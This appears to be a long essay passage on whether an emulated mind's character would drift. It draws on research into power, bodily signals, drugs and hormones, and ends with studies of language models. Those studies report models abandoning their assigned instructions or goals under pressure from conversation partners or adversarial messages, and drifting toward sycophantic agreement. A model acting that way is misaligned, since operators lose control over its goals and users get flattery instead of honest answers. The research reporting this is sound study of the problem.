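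An earlier experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, which MacLellan reviews, had a similar result. Students divided work between themselves and absent people. Those who generally viewed relationships as exchanges gave more of the work to the absent people, while those who felt responsible for others took more themselves. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports on a review by the psychologist Melissa Williams, who found that personality, individualism, values and desire for power all help determine whether leaders behave ethically. The article also cites a German comparison of 76 inmates convicted of serious white-collar crimes with 150 managers, in which the inmates were more narcissistic. Since researchers measured the narcissism after the crimes, it could have been a cause or a result of them.

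This disagreement matters a great deal when choosing whom to emulate. If power magnifies character, choosing a decent person becomes more valuable as the emulation gains power, because that person would behave better with power than without it. If power erodes everyone's restraint, a good choice only delays the problem. Bendahan's results on honesty favour erosion, while DeCelles and colleagues' results on moral identity favour magnification. Neither is decisive, because the studies measured different qualities and their samples were fairly small.

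Magnification would not be wholly reassuring either. Suppose a source is generous to her friends and indifferent to strangers. Her indifference does little harm in ordinary life because she has little effect on strangers. But her emulation might make decisions for millions of people it had never met. If power magnified both tendencies, the indifference would matter far more than the generosity, even though nothing about her had drifted. To prevent this, selectors would have had to notice a fault that her earlier life gave her no occasion to show.

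### Promotion and wealth

Studies that follow people for years give little sign that a modest rise in position transforms them. Niess and Zacher (2015), in *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, used five years of data on Australian employees to compare people who moved up into managerial and professional jobs with similar people who did not. More open people were more likely to move up, and those who moved up then became more open relative to those who did not. This looks more like learning from a varied job than like corruption. But the Big Five does not measure honesty or entitlement directly, and new managers usually still report to someone else, which limits their power.

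Research on wealth once seemed to show a worse effect. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff et al., 2012) reported seven studies. In California, drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles and pedestrians. Participants led to think of themselves as high in rank took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

Later work has largely failed to support the general claim. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015), in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, analysed large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries and found that people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, had envelopes containing money delivered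 to the wrong homes in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them than poor households did, apparently because they needed the money less. None of these studies followed people as they became rich, so even a consistent difference would not have shown that wealth changes character.

Lotteries come closer to isolating the effect of wealth, because chance decides which players become richer. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) followed British lottery winners through a long-running household survey. People became more likely after larger wins to support the Conservatives and to think that ordinary people already received a fair share of the nation's wealth. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed American winners and found a narrower effect. Winners were more hostile to estate taxes,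 but their broader views about inequality hardly differed.

The American result suggests that people first change their minds on issues where the change benefits them. An emulation with a long record of success might come to favour rules that protect its position, such as limits on restarting old copies, while its other opinions stay the same. But lottery winners are only a partial guide, because a million pounds gives them comfort and independence but hardly any control over other people.

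### Long-serving rulers

The best-known version of the claim that high office changes personality is *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), by David Owen, a former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson. They reviewed the lives of American presidents and British prime ministers from a hundred-year period and proposed a disorder that people acquire through power. They list 14 symptoms, including excessive confidence in one's own judgement, contempt for advice and a belief that one answers only to history or God. A diagnosis requires at least three, including at least one of the five they consider unique to the syndrome. Their clearest cases are David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

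Owen and Davidson think hubris syndrome develops when a leader has great power for years with few constraints, and that it usually fades once the leader leaves office. If so, an emulation with a lasting advantage would be under the conditions that produce the syndrome, and it might not fade because the emulation would never lose its power.

The evidence is weak, though. The same two men devised the criteria and applied them, knowing how each leader's career had turned out. They did not use independent raters who were unaware of the theory, or compare the leaders with people who had held less powerful jobs for as long. Voters also tend to choose confident candidates. A prime minister who appears more certain after ten years may have become more certain, or may have been just as certain before and now feel less need to hide it.

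Dictators who rule for decades have more power than any president, but their records are even harder to interpret. If most long-serving dictators are suspicious, that could be because power made them suspicious, because the plots against them were real, or because more trusting dictators lost office early. Hereditary monarchs are more useful in one respect, since they inherit power rather than seek it. But they grow up expecting to rule, and we have no personality tests from before and after their coronations.

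### Selection, change and accountability

Powerful people may behave badly because bad people seek power, because power changes those who have it, or because nobody can hold them to account. Bendahan and colleagues point out that selection and change are hard to tell apart in real organisations. As with the copies of Ann and Ben, selection can produce a pattern without changing anyone. Suppose one employee in ten is ruthless, and at each of four promotions a ruthless candidate is three times as likely to succeed as anyone else. The ratio of ruthless people to others starts at 1 to 9 and triples with each promotion, reaching 81 to 9, so 90 percent of the people at the top are ruthless.

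Much of what history records about powerful people may reflect how they gained power, which supports Feygin and colleagues' advice to choose a source with little desire for it. But their plan relies on volunteers, who might be attracted by the chance of great influence.

The effect of accountability is easier to see. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of Brazilian towns that the federal government chose by lottery. Mayors could serve only two terms in a row, and those who could still stand for re-election misappropriated 27 percent less money than those who could not. Mayors in their last term have also been in office longer, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in ability and experience.

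Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium, where parliament limited what he could do. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where his agents imposed forced labour with mass killing and mutilation. He had the same personality in both places. Racism and distance surely contributed to the cruelty, but the effect of power on a ruler's character can't by itself explain why he governed the two countries so differently in the same years.

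Laboratory studies suggest that being seen matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that how feeling powerful affected helping depended partly on whether others could see the behaviour. In the Swiss experiment, all the leaders were anonymous and no follower could punish them. Even among leaders whose power never increased and who had not endorsed the harmful option, 53 percent chose it at least once in the last two stages. Increasing leaders' power made harmful choices more common although accountability did not change, so impunity does not fully explain those choices.

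If an emulation misbehaves because nobody is watching, its values may never have changed, and better supervision should improve its conduct at once. If years of power have changed what it cares about, it might behave well under supervision but return to its new habits whenever supervision lapsed. An experiment could begin to tell these cases apart by giving people power, taking it away and seeing whether they go back to their earlier behaviour. The Swiss experiment did not test this, because its leaders only ever gained power.

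### The missing long-term evidence

Researchers lack a long record of the same people before, during and after they held serious power. Psychologists could build one by studying candidates in close elections. Narrow winners and narrow losers are probably similar on average, so comparing them partly approximates a randomized experiment. Psychologists could test both groups before the vote and every few years afterwards, continuing after the winners had left office. They would also need to record how much each person controlled and who could remove them, because a mayor with a strict auditor has less unchecked power than a mayor without one.

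Even then, changes in character would be hard to measure. Powerful people hear less criticism, so they may not know how they have changed, and their subordinates have reasons to be polite about them. The best judges would be old friends who wanted nothing from them, though hidden tests with real money at stake would be more reliable still. A politician's career seldom lasts more than forty years, so the study could show whether the effect of power grows, levels off or wears off within that time, but not over longer periods.

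Emulations would allow a much cleaner comparison. Researchers could start two copies from the same saved state, give one control over other emulations' resources, and have the other do similar work without that control. The copies would begin with identical characters, so selection could not explain a difference between them. With many such pairs, researchers could separate the effect of power from chance. The hard part would be giving a copy power that it believed was real without letting it harm anyone.

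## Personality after the loss or alteration of bodily signals

A living brain constantly receives signals from its body, so an emulation would need a substitute for that body. People whose injuries cut off many of these signals mostly keep their emotions, though some feel fear and anger less strongly. However, some drugs that alter brain chemistry have turned careful savers into compulsive gamblers. For a mind meant to run for centuries, a slight error in its simulated brain chemistry may therefore be more dangerous than a missing sensation.

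### What a simulated body has to supply

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. Much of this information travels along nerves. The spinal cord carries signals about touch, pain, temperature and limb position, along with some signals from the internal organs. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut to the base of the brain, bypassing the spinal cord.

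Other signals travel through the blood. Hormones such as cortisol, testosterone and oestrogen affect mood and energy, and the gut releases hormones that influence hunger. Immune proteins can also change how a person feels. Udina and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of hepatitis C patients treated with interferon alpha, one such protein, and found that about a quarter became depressed. Gut microbes may affect the brain too, but the evidence that they alter human personality is weak.

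In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom propose connecting the emulated brain to a body simulator that would turn the brain's motor signals into movement and send sensations back. The simulator would also supply nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. They estimate that human metabolism involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change slowly enough for a computer to track them easily.

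Knowing which chemicals to simulate is harder. In 2008, researchers knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond to other signals. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to find dozens more. An emulation built without one of these chemicals would lack its effects for as long as it ran, unless somebody noticed and added it.

The roadmap distinguishes an adequate body, which gives the emulation enough information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost exactly like the original. It suggests the first emulations would need only an adequate body. This is a sensible standard for a demonstration, but an emulation could walk, talk and pass a memory test even if its simulated cortisol were too high.

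Mineault and colleagues also consider the embodied digital twin, a model that engineers would train on recordings of brain activity and behaviour and then let control a virtual body. In one experiment, a network learned to move a virtual rat the way real rats moved, and its activity came to resemble activity in the real rats' brains. The virtual bodies in this research are mainly bones, joints, muscles and external senses, so they would supply little of the body's chemistry. Mineault and colleagues also expect a gap between any virtual world and the real one, which engineers could reduce by training the twin further inside the simulation. For a twin of a particular person, that extra training could itself cause drift.

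### Spinal cord injury and the strength of emotions

Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation given a generic spinal cord might be practically paralysed for subjective months while it learned to use its body. They doubt that this would threaten its identity, since people with spinal injuries remain the same people. The dispute over whether those people's emotions stay the same is much older. In 1884 William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in the body, so that we feel afraid because we sense our heart pounding. If he was right, someone who can no longer sense most of the body should have weaker emotions. The physiologist Walter Cannon disagreed, partly because animals still behaved emotionally after surgeons had cut the relevant nerves.

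Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, tested the idea by interviewing 25 male American veterans a median of 11 years after their spinal injuries. He asked them to compare their feelings before and after the injury.

| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
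| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

The change in fear seemed to depend on the level of the injury. All ten men with injuries at the neck or upper chest, which cut off the most sensation, reported less fear. None of the five with injuries at the base of the spine did. Three of those five reported more fear, and all three described a fear of falling. One man with a neck injury said that he got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another still shouted when he saw an injustice, because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he felt little heat when he did. He had apparently kept his sense of injustice and his willingness to act on it.

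The design has serious weaknesses. The men were recalling feelings from up to 17 years earlier, and aging alone could have calmed their tempers. Hohmann had no comparison group and expected to find weaker emotions. Some of the men had given an earlier interviewer different answers. Hohmann, who was himself paraplegic, which helped the men trust him, concluded that they had misled the earlier interviewer, but they may also have sensed what he expected to hear. These weaknesses less easily explain the pattern across injury levels, but men with higher injuries were also more disabled and may have had fewer occasions for anger or fear.

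Later studies have mostly found no general loss of emotion. Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) also asked patients to compare their emotions before and after injury, and the patients reported becoming more emotionally excitable overall. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) added comparison groups in *Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience* and found that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions. They concluded that sensing bodily arousal is not necessary for emotion, although it may sometimes strengthen it. Cobos and colleagues (2002) also found no general weakening of feeling when they showed emotional pictures to patients and uninjured people and measured reactions such as heart rate and startle.

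Smaller changes remain possible. Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, discuss a study in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes. According to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), the patients in Guadagni and colleagues' *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (2019) were more likely to work out what other people felt than to share the feeling. An emulation that changed in this way might still identify a client's distress correctly but be less moved by it.

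*Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes*, a review by Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), draws the stronger conclusion that losing the body-brain connection profoundly alters both thought and emotion. But besides removing signals, a spinal injury often causes lasting pain and can leave the nerves that prepare the body for danger overactive. It also leaves the vagus nerve, the face and the hormones largely intact, so these patients can't show what would happen to a mind with no body at all.

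### Losing bodily reactions or the ability to move

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease, usually of middle or old age, that damages the nerves controlling heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. Patients can still walk and feel touch, but a fright no longer makes their hearts race, so their brains don't receive that signal. In *Neuroanatomical Basis for First- and Second-Order Representations of Bodily States*, Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001) scanned patients' brains during mental and physical tasks. Several regions that track the body's state were active in different ways than in healthy people, but the patients' emotional impairments were subtle. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested patients' social and motivational functioning and concluded that it did not depend critically on feedback from these bodily responses.

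Damage to the parts of the brain that receive bodily signals may have a greater effect than loss of the signals themselves. Lecture notes from Le Moyne College describe people with damage to one such area, the right somatosensory cortex, whose bodies reacted normally to emotional music but who reported little feeling. The notes are a second-hand summary, but they suggest that a fault in an emulated brain could matter more than missing input from a simulated body.

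Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme disability, in which damage to the brainstem paralyses almost the entire body while the person remains conscious. Many patients can communicate only by moving their eyes. In the best-known survey, Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to take part. Ninety-one replied, and 65 answered the questions on quality of life. Of those 65, 47 (72 percent) described themselves as happy.

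The unhappiest patients may well have been less likely to reply. The share of the 168 patients who were happy could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone who gave no usable answer was unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also reports that only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, 58 percent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 percent wanted euthanasia.

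People with locked-in syndrome can remain happy for years. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. This result covers only patients who survived to the second survey. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients rate their lives more positively than carers and relatives assume. An emulation's operators could also underestimate its well-being if they imagined how they would feel in its place.

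These surveys measured wellbeing, not traits or values. Locked-in patients also usually keep much of their bodily sensation, so their experience mainly shows how people cope when they can no longer act. A small study of veterans reported by NEJM Clinician also measured wellbeing, and men with spinal injuries rated their quality of life as better than normal. The men with higher injuries had lived with them for 28 years on average. A person can become content with a new life while changing in ways that a quality-of-life questionnaire doesn't measure.

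### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Changes in bodily signals might alter character by affecting decisions, even if emotions remain strong. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. They could score normally on intelligence tests yet ruin their finances and friendships. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, considering an option that has gone badly before causes a bodily reaction, such as a tightening stomach. The brain senses this reaction, which steers the person away from the option before they have reasoned about it.

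Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) devised the Iowa gambling task to study this. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties of $1,250 for every ten cards, an average loss of $25 a card. The other two pay $50 a card but carry penalties of $250 for every ten, an average gain of $25 a card. Healthy players gradually move to the second pair, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to keep choosing from the first.

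In a later experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with the decks, but the patients did not. The hypothesis predicts this result, but critics have offered other explanations. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have needed a bodily warning. Fellows and Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared sooner, patients with ventromedial damage chose as well as healthy people.

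Patients with impaired bodily feedback provide a more direct test. North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the task to people with spinal injuries at the neck, who chose about as well as uninjured people. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these patients' brains still received bodily signals through the vagus nerve and hormones. Damasio also proposed an "as-if body loop", in which the brain imitates a bodily reaction without waiting for the body. Such a loop could explain why the patients chose well, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to refute.

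If the loop exists, an emulation should keep its source's learned reactions on the first day, even with a crude body. The emulation of a scrupulous accountant, for example, might still feel something like a knot in its stomach when it considers hiding a debt. But the loop presumably learned to imitate bodily signals from a real body, and nobody knows whether its imitations would stay accurate after centuries with a different body.

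### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement, motivation and learning from rewards. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. It found at least one of these behaviours in 17.1 percent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of the others.

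If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would account for about ten extra cases per hundred patients. The study examined patients only once and did not assign treatment at random, so some of the difference may have another cause. Younger patients, for instance, are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop these problems. But people who take the drugs for other conditions, such as restless legs, can develop the same compulsions, which often subside when doctors reduce the dose. The drugs are therefore very probably a cause, although more than four in five patients taking them had none of the four disorders.

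A likely explanation involves the learning rule from the word-pair simulation. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine signals the difference between what happened and what the mind predicted. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) found that Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes when on medication and from bad outcomes when off it.

Suppose a fault in an emulation adds a constant amount to this signal:

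change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the mind predicted + error)

The expectation settles at the true average plus the error, where the bracket averages zero. If every outcome registered as $30 better than it was, a deck that loses $25 a card would seem to gain $5, and the good decks would seem to gain $55. The mind would still prefer the good decks, but it would rather play the bad deck than stop. Further experience would not correct the mistake, because every new card would carry the same error. An emulation with this fault could come to like risky ventures while reasoning normally and sincerely believing in caution.

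### Steroids and sex hormones

Dopamine acts within the brain, so a dopamine fault would belong to the brain model. A disturbance in hormones from the rest of the body is a closer parallel to a fault in the body simulator. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program (1972) monitored hospital patients taking prednisone, which acts like the hormone cortisol. Psychiatric reactions, which can include euphoria and psychosis, occurred in 1.3 percent of patients taking up to 40 milligrams a day, 4.6 percent of those taking 41 to 80, and 18.4 percent of those taking more. Sicker patients may have received higher doses, but the steep rise suggests the drug was at least partly responsible.

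Such reactions usually end after treatment, but a longer excess may have lasting effects. In Cushing's disease, a tumour makes the body produce too much cortisol, often for years. Tiemensma and colleagues (2010) found more psychological problems and maladaptive personality traits in people cured of the disease than in healthy people. Nobody had tested the patients before they fell ill, so the study can't show how much each had changed.

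People also differ widely in how they respond to the same hormone. Pope, Kouri and Hudson (2000) gave men testosterone in doses that rose to 600 milligrams a week, about six times a normal replacement dose. Of the 50 men who completed the trial, 42 showed little psychological change, six became mildly hypomanic (unusually elated, energetic or irritable) and two became markedly so. Schmidt and colleagues (1998) used a drug to suppress the ovarian hormones of women with severe premenstrual symptoms, then restored the hormones in those who had improved. The symptoms returned in these women, but women with no history of them had no mood change after the same procedure.

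An ordinary hormone level can be harmless for one person and distressing for another, so engineers could not safely give every emulation the same average body. They would need months of hormone records from the person being scanned, because levels on the day of the scan might not be typical. If a volunteer was frightened that morning and the engineers copied her cortisol level as a permanent setting, her emulation could stay anxious for a thousand years.

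### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send regular electrical pulses into a small region of the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. The treatment changes brain activity rather than sensation, and patients and relatives have sometimes reported personality changes. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients' movement had greatly improved, but 19 of them had trouble relating to themselves, such as no longer feeling like the same person.

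Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* that the ethical literature on deep brain stimulation (DBS) makes claims that go beyond the evidence. They found that many articles relied on a few case reports or on other theoretical articles, and that few contained first-hand data. After the operation, doctors often reduce a Parkinson's patient's dopamine drugs, the disease continues to progress, and a patient who can suddenly move more easily may have to adjust to a marriage that had been organized around their care. Any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the electrodes. Their criticism weakens claims that personality changes are common after DBS, but a shortage of good studies doesn't show that they are rare.

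Individual cases can be persuasive when doctors switch the stimulation on and off. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a Dutch man who became manic under stimulation and ran up large debts. With the stimulator off, he was mentally competent but severely disabled, and no setting relieved the disability without causing mania. While it was off, he chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. The repeated reversal makes the stimulation the obvious cause of his mania, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

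### Whether chemistry matters more than sensation

The strongest evidence of altered conduct comes from cases in which chemistry or brain activity changed. Losing sensation may weaken the physical force of fear or anger, but most patients who lose sensation still have strong emotions and choose sensibly. A dopamine drug, however, can change what a person pursues. This makes some sense, because losing a sensation removes one kind of information the brain uses, whereas changing a neuromodulator can affect how the brain values and learns from every kind of information.

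The comparison is unfair, however, because researchers who studied lost sensation mostly asked about emotions and quality of life, while those who studied drugs looked for compulsions and psychiatric reactions. A spinal patient who had slowly become less generous might not appear in either literature. The drug doses were also large, whereas an engineer's mistake might be tiny. And the two kinds of change overlap, since a body that senses danger releases hormones. A fair comparison would give both groups of patients the same tests of traits and values before and after the change, but it is difficult to test people before an injury that nobody can predict.

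Engineers can still use the evidence to set reasonable priorities. An emulation could probably manage for a while with dull touch or no sense of smell if it had enough to see and do, but its neuromodulators and hormones would need more care from the start.

### A small error that lasts for centuries

Even a very accurate emulation would not behave exactly like its source. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that a replica of a particular person would diverge from the original over time, partly because neural activity is random. Sandberg and Bostrom in effect reply that random differences need not matter if the model's errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise, because the emulation then behaves as the original might have.

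This argument is weaker for an error that always points in the same direction. Suppose chance events shift a trait slightly up or down each day, and the shifts accumulate. After *n* days, the typical total shift is √*n* times the daily one, because many shifts cancel out. A constant error does not cancel, so its total is *n* times its daily size. An error one-hundredth the size of the daily noise would therefore equal the typical shift from chance after 10,000 (100²) days. This is about 27 subjective years, or ten calendar days at 1,000 times human speed.

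Whether the error keeps accumulating depends on how the mind responds to it. In the table, a simulated hormone is assumed to raise irritability by 0.01 SD in the first year. In the second column, the same push continues unopposed every year. In the third, the mind also loses 1.5 percent of its accumulated shift each year, as in the earlier steady-decay example. In the fourth, the mind adapts to the hormone, so each year's push is 10 percent weaker than the last.

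| Subjective years | Nothing opposes the push | The mind is pulled back | The mind adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.07 SD |
| 100 | 1.0 SD | 0.5 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 1,000 | 10 SD | 0.7 SD | 0.1 SD |

Like the earlier straight-line forecasts, the figure of 10 SD is unrealistic, but it shows that something would have to stop the change. The three cases are too similar to distinguish with any ordinary questionnaire after ten years, but after a thousand they range from a trivial change to a mind with an unrecognisable temper. Cells often become less sensitive to a chemical that is always present, which is some biological support for adaptation. But adaptation was evidently incomplete in the patients who kept gambling while their dose was stable.

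Small changes could also reinforce themselves. A slightly more irritable emulation might quarrel with its companions, drive them away and become even more irritable. If the error were in body software they all shared, the companions might be changing in the same way and not notice the difference.

Mineault and colleagues suggest judging long simulations as scientists judge climate models, by whether the overall pattern of behaviour is right rather than whether each day matches. This suits an emulation, since nobody expects it to copy its source's every move. But the pattern would have to match that particular source, because an emulation of a patient person could become much more irritable and still behave like a normal human being.

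## Tests of character drift in language models that imitate people

Researchers can already test language models for changes in character, which they can't yet do with emulations. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing and can give them a character to play, such as a helpful assistant or a particular person. Researchers can then test a model as often as they like while it works through thousands of steps. Models reproduce many of a person's stated opinions but much less of what sets that person apart. A model's assigned character and goals can also shift within a single session.

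### How a language model differs from an emulation

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, or connection strengths, which usually stay fixed while people use it. Its behaviour changes during a conversation because the text it uses to produce the next word, called its context, grows. The context normally opens with a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's character or goal. If operators delete the context, the model is exactly as it was before the conversation. An emulation would store experience by changing its simulated synapses, so its operators would have no separate text to delete.

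When a long session outgrows the model's context, software can replace the older text with a summary or save notes for the model to look up later. A model also learned from a huge number of writers rather than from one person, and further training then gave it the manner of an assistant. When it imitates one person, it plays a role on top of this default character and can drop the role, whereas an emulation of that person would have no other character to return to.

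### How well models imitate a particular person

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a model information about each person and asked it to answer further questions as that person would. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

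Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built imitations of people, called digital twins, from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared the people's answers with their twins' answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Identical survey answers (Park and colleagues) | Accuracy (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation (Peng and colleagues) |
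|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not reported | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Age, sex, education and similar facts | 60.4% | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Detailed self-reports | 72.8% | 74.8% | 0.20 |

When Park's participants answered the same survey questions two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. The best imitations came fairly close to that.

The accuracy figures from Peng and colleagues are less impressive than they look, because they measure how close each twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and every twin answers 4. The average error is 1.2 points out of a possible 6, so the twins are 80 percent accurate without distinguishing between people at all. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher. It was 0.20, which means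 this tendency was weak.

The two studies differ in their models and methods, but the questions probably matter as well. A model given somebody's views on religion and the family can often predict a related view, whereas many of Peng's studies put people in unfamiliar situations. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 members of the German panel and tested the twins on 183 withheld questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.59, perhaps partly because the withheld questions came from the same survey as the rest. Giving the model a person's original answers worked better than giving it a written portrait based on them.

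Park's economic games come closest of these tests to measuring how values affect behavior, because they test trust and fairness when money is at stake. Detailed self-reports did not improve the imitations in these games, but they did improve predictions of Big Five scores, raising the correlation from 0.73 to 0.86. An imitation could therefore describe its source's character quite well and still treat people differently than the source would when fairness costs money.

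Imitations may be least accurate for the people a project would want to imitate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models tried to reproduce individuals' personality scores, they mostly stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults, with GPT-4 a partial exception. If the source is far more honest than average, an imitation could start with roughly the level of honesty that the steady-decay formula gives for an emulation after several centuries. Anyone testing an imitation for drift would need to compare it with its own first-day answers as well as with its source, or they would mistake this initial error for change.

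### Losing an assigned character in conversation

Early tests of drift used characters much simpler than real people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the instruction, from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

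Li and colleagues suspected that a process they call attention decay causes the loss of character. When a model generates a word, it gives different weights to different parts of the context. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the weight on the system prompt dropped each time the speaker changed. A correction that raises this weight gave a better balance between stability and performance than two alternatives. But the researchers showed only that the loss of attention and the loss of character happen together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

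A model that loses its role tends to drift towards its default behaviour rather than a random character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later studies, including one in which models forgot users' instructions and returned to that default. It adds that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, may pull models away from socially unusual characters. An imitation of a blunt loner might therefore grow more agreeable over a long conversation, even if nothing in the loner's life suggests that he would.

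Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics and converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a region of this number space typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they moved towards each other, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and was little influenced by them, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

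Ko and Geiping also describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. If so, a trait too mild to notice in one mind could become extreme in a closed group of its copies. The same might happen among emulations copied from one person.

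### Goals under pressure

A project may care less about an emulation's manner than about whether it keeps working towards the right end. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) managed the portfolio, with a system prompt telling them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one:

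goal drift = share of budget invested according to the goal when undisturbed − share when tested

If an agent invests 80 percent of its budget in low-emission companies when left alone and 60 percent under pressure, its score is 0.2.

In one test, the agents received news and emails favouring the opposite goal for 30 simulated quarters. When the system prompt stated the goal briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or honesty, for example by describing how a different strategy would help pension funds. A system prompt telling the agent to ignore everything except its goal removed most of the drift.

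It helped less in a second test, where agents pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some over 90,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). In the hardest conditions, though, it kept a few shares that it should have sold. The agents generally stopped buying the wrong shares more readily than they sold those they already had.

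Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with an equally long block of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the context wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' past replies with random text, the agents tended to continue it. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

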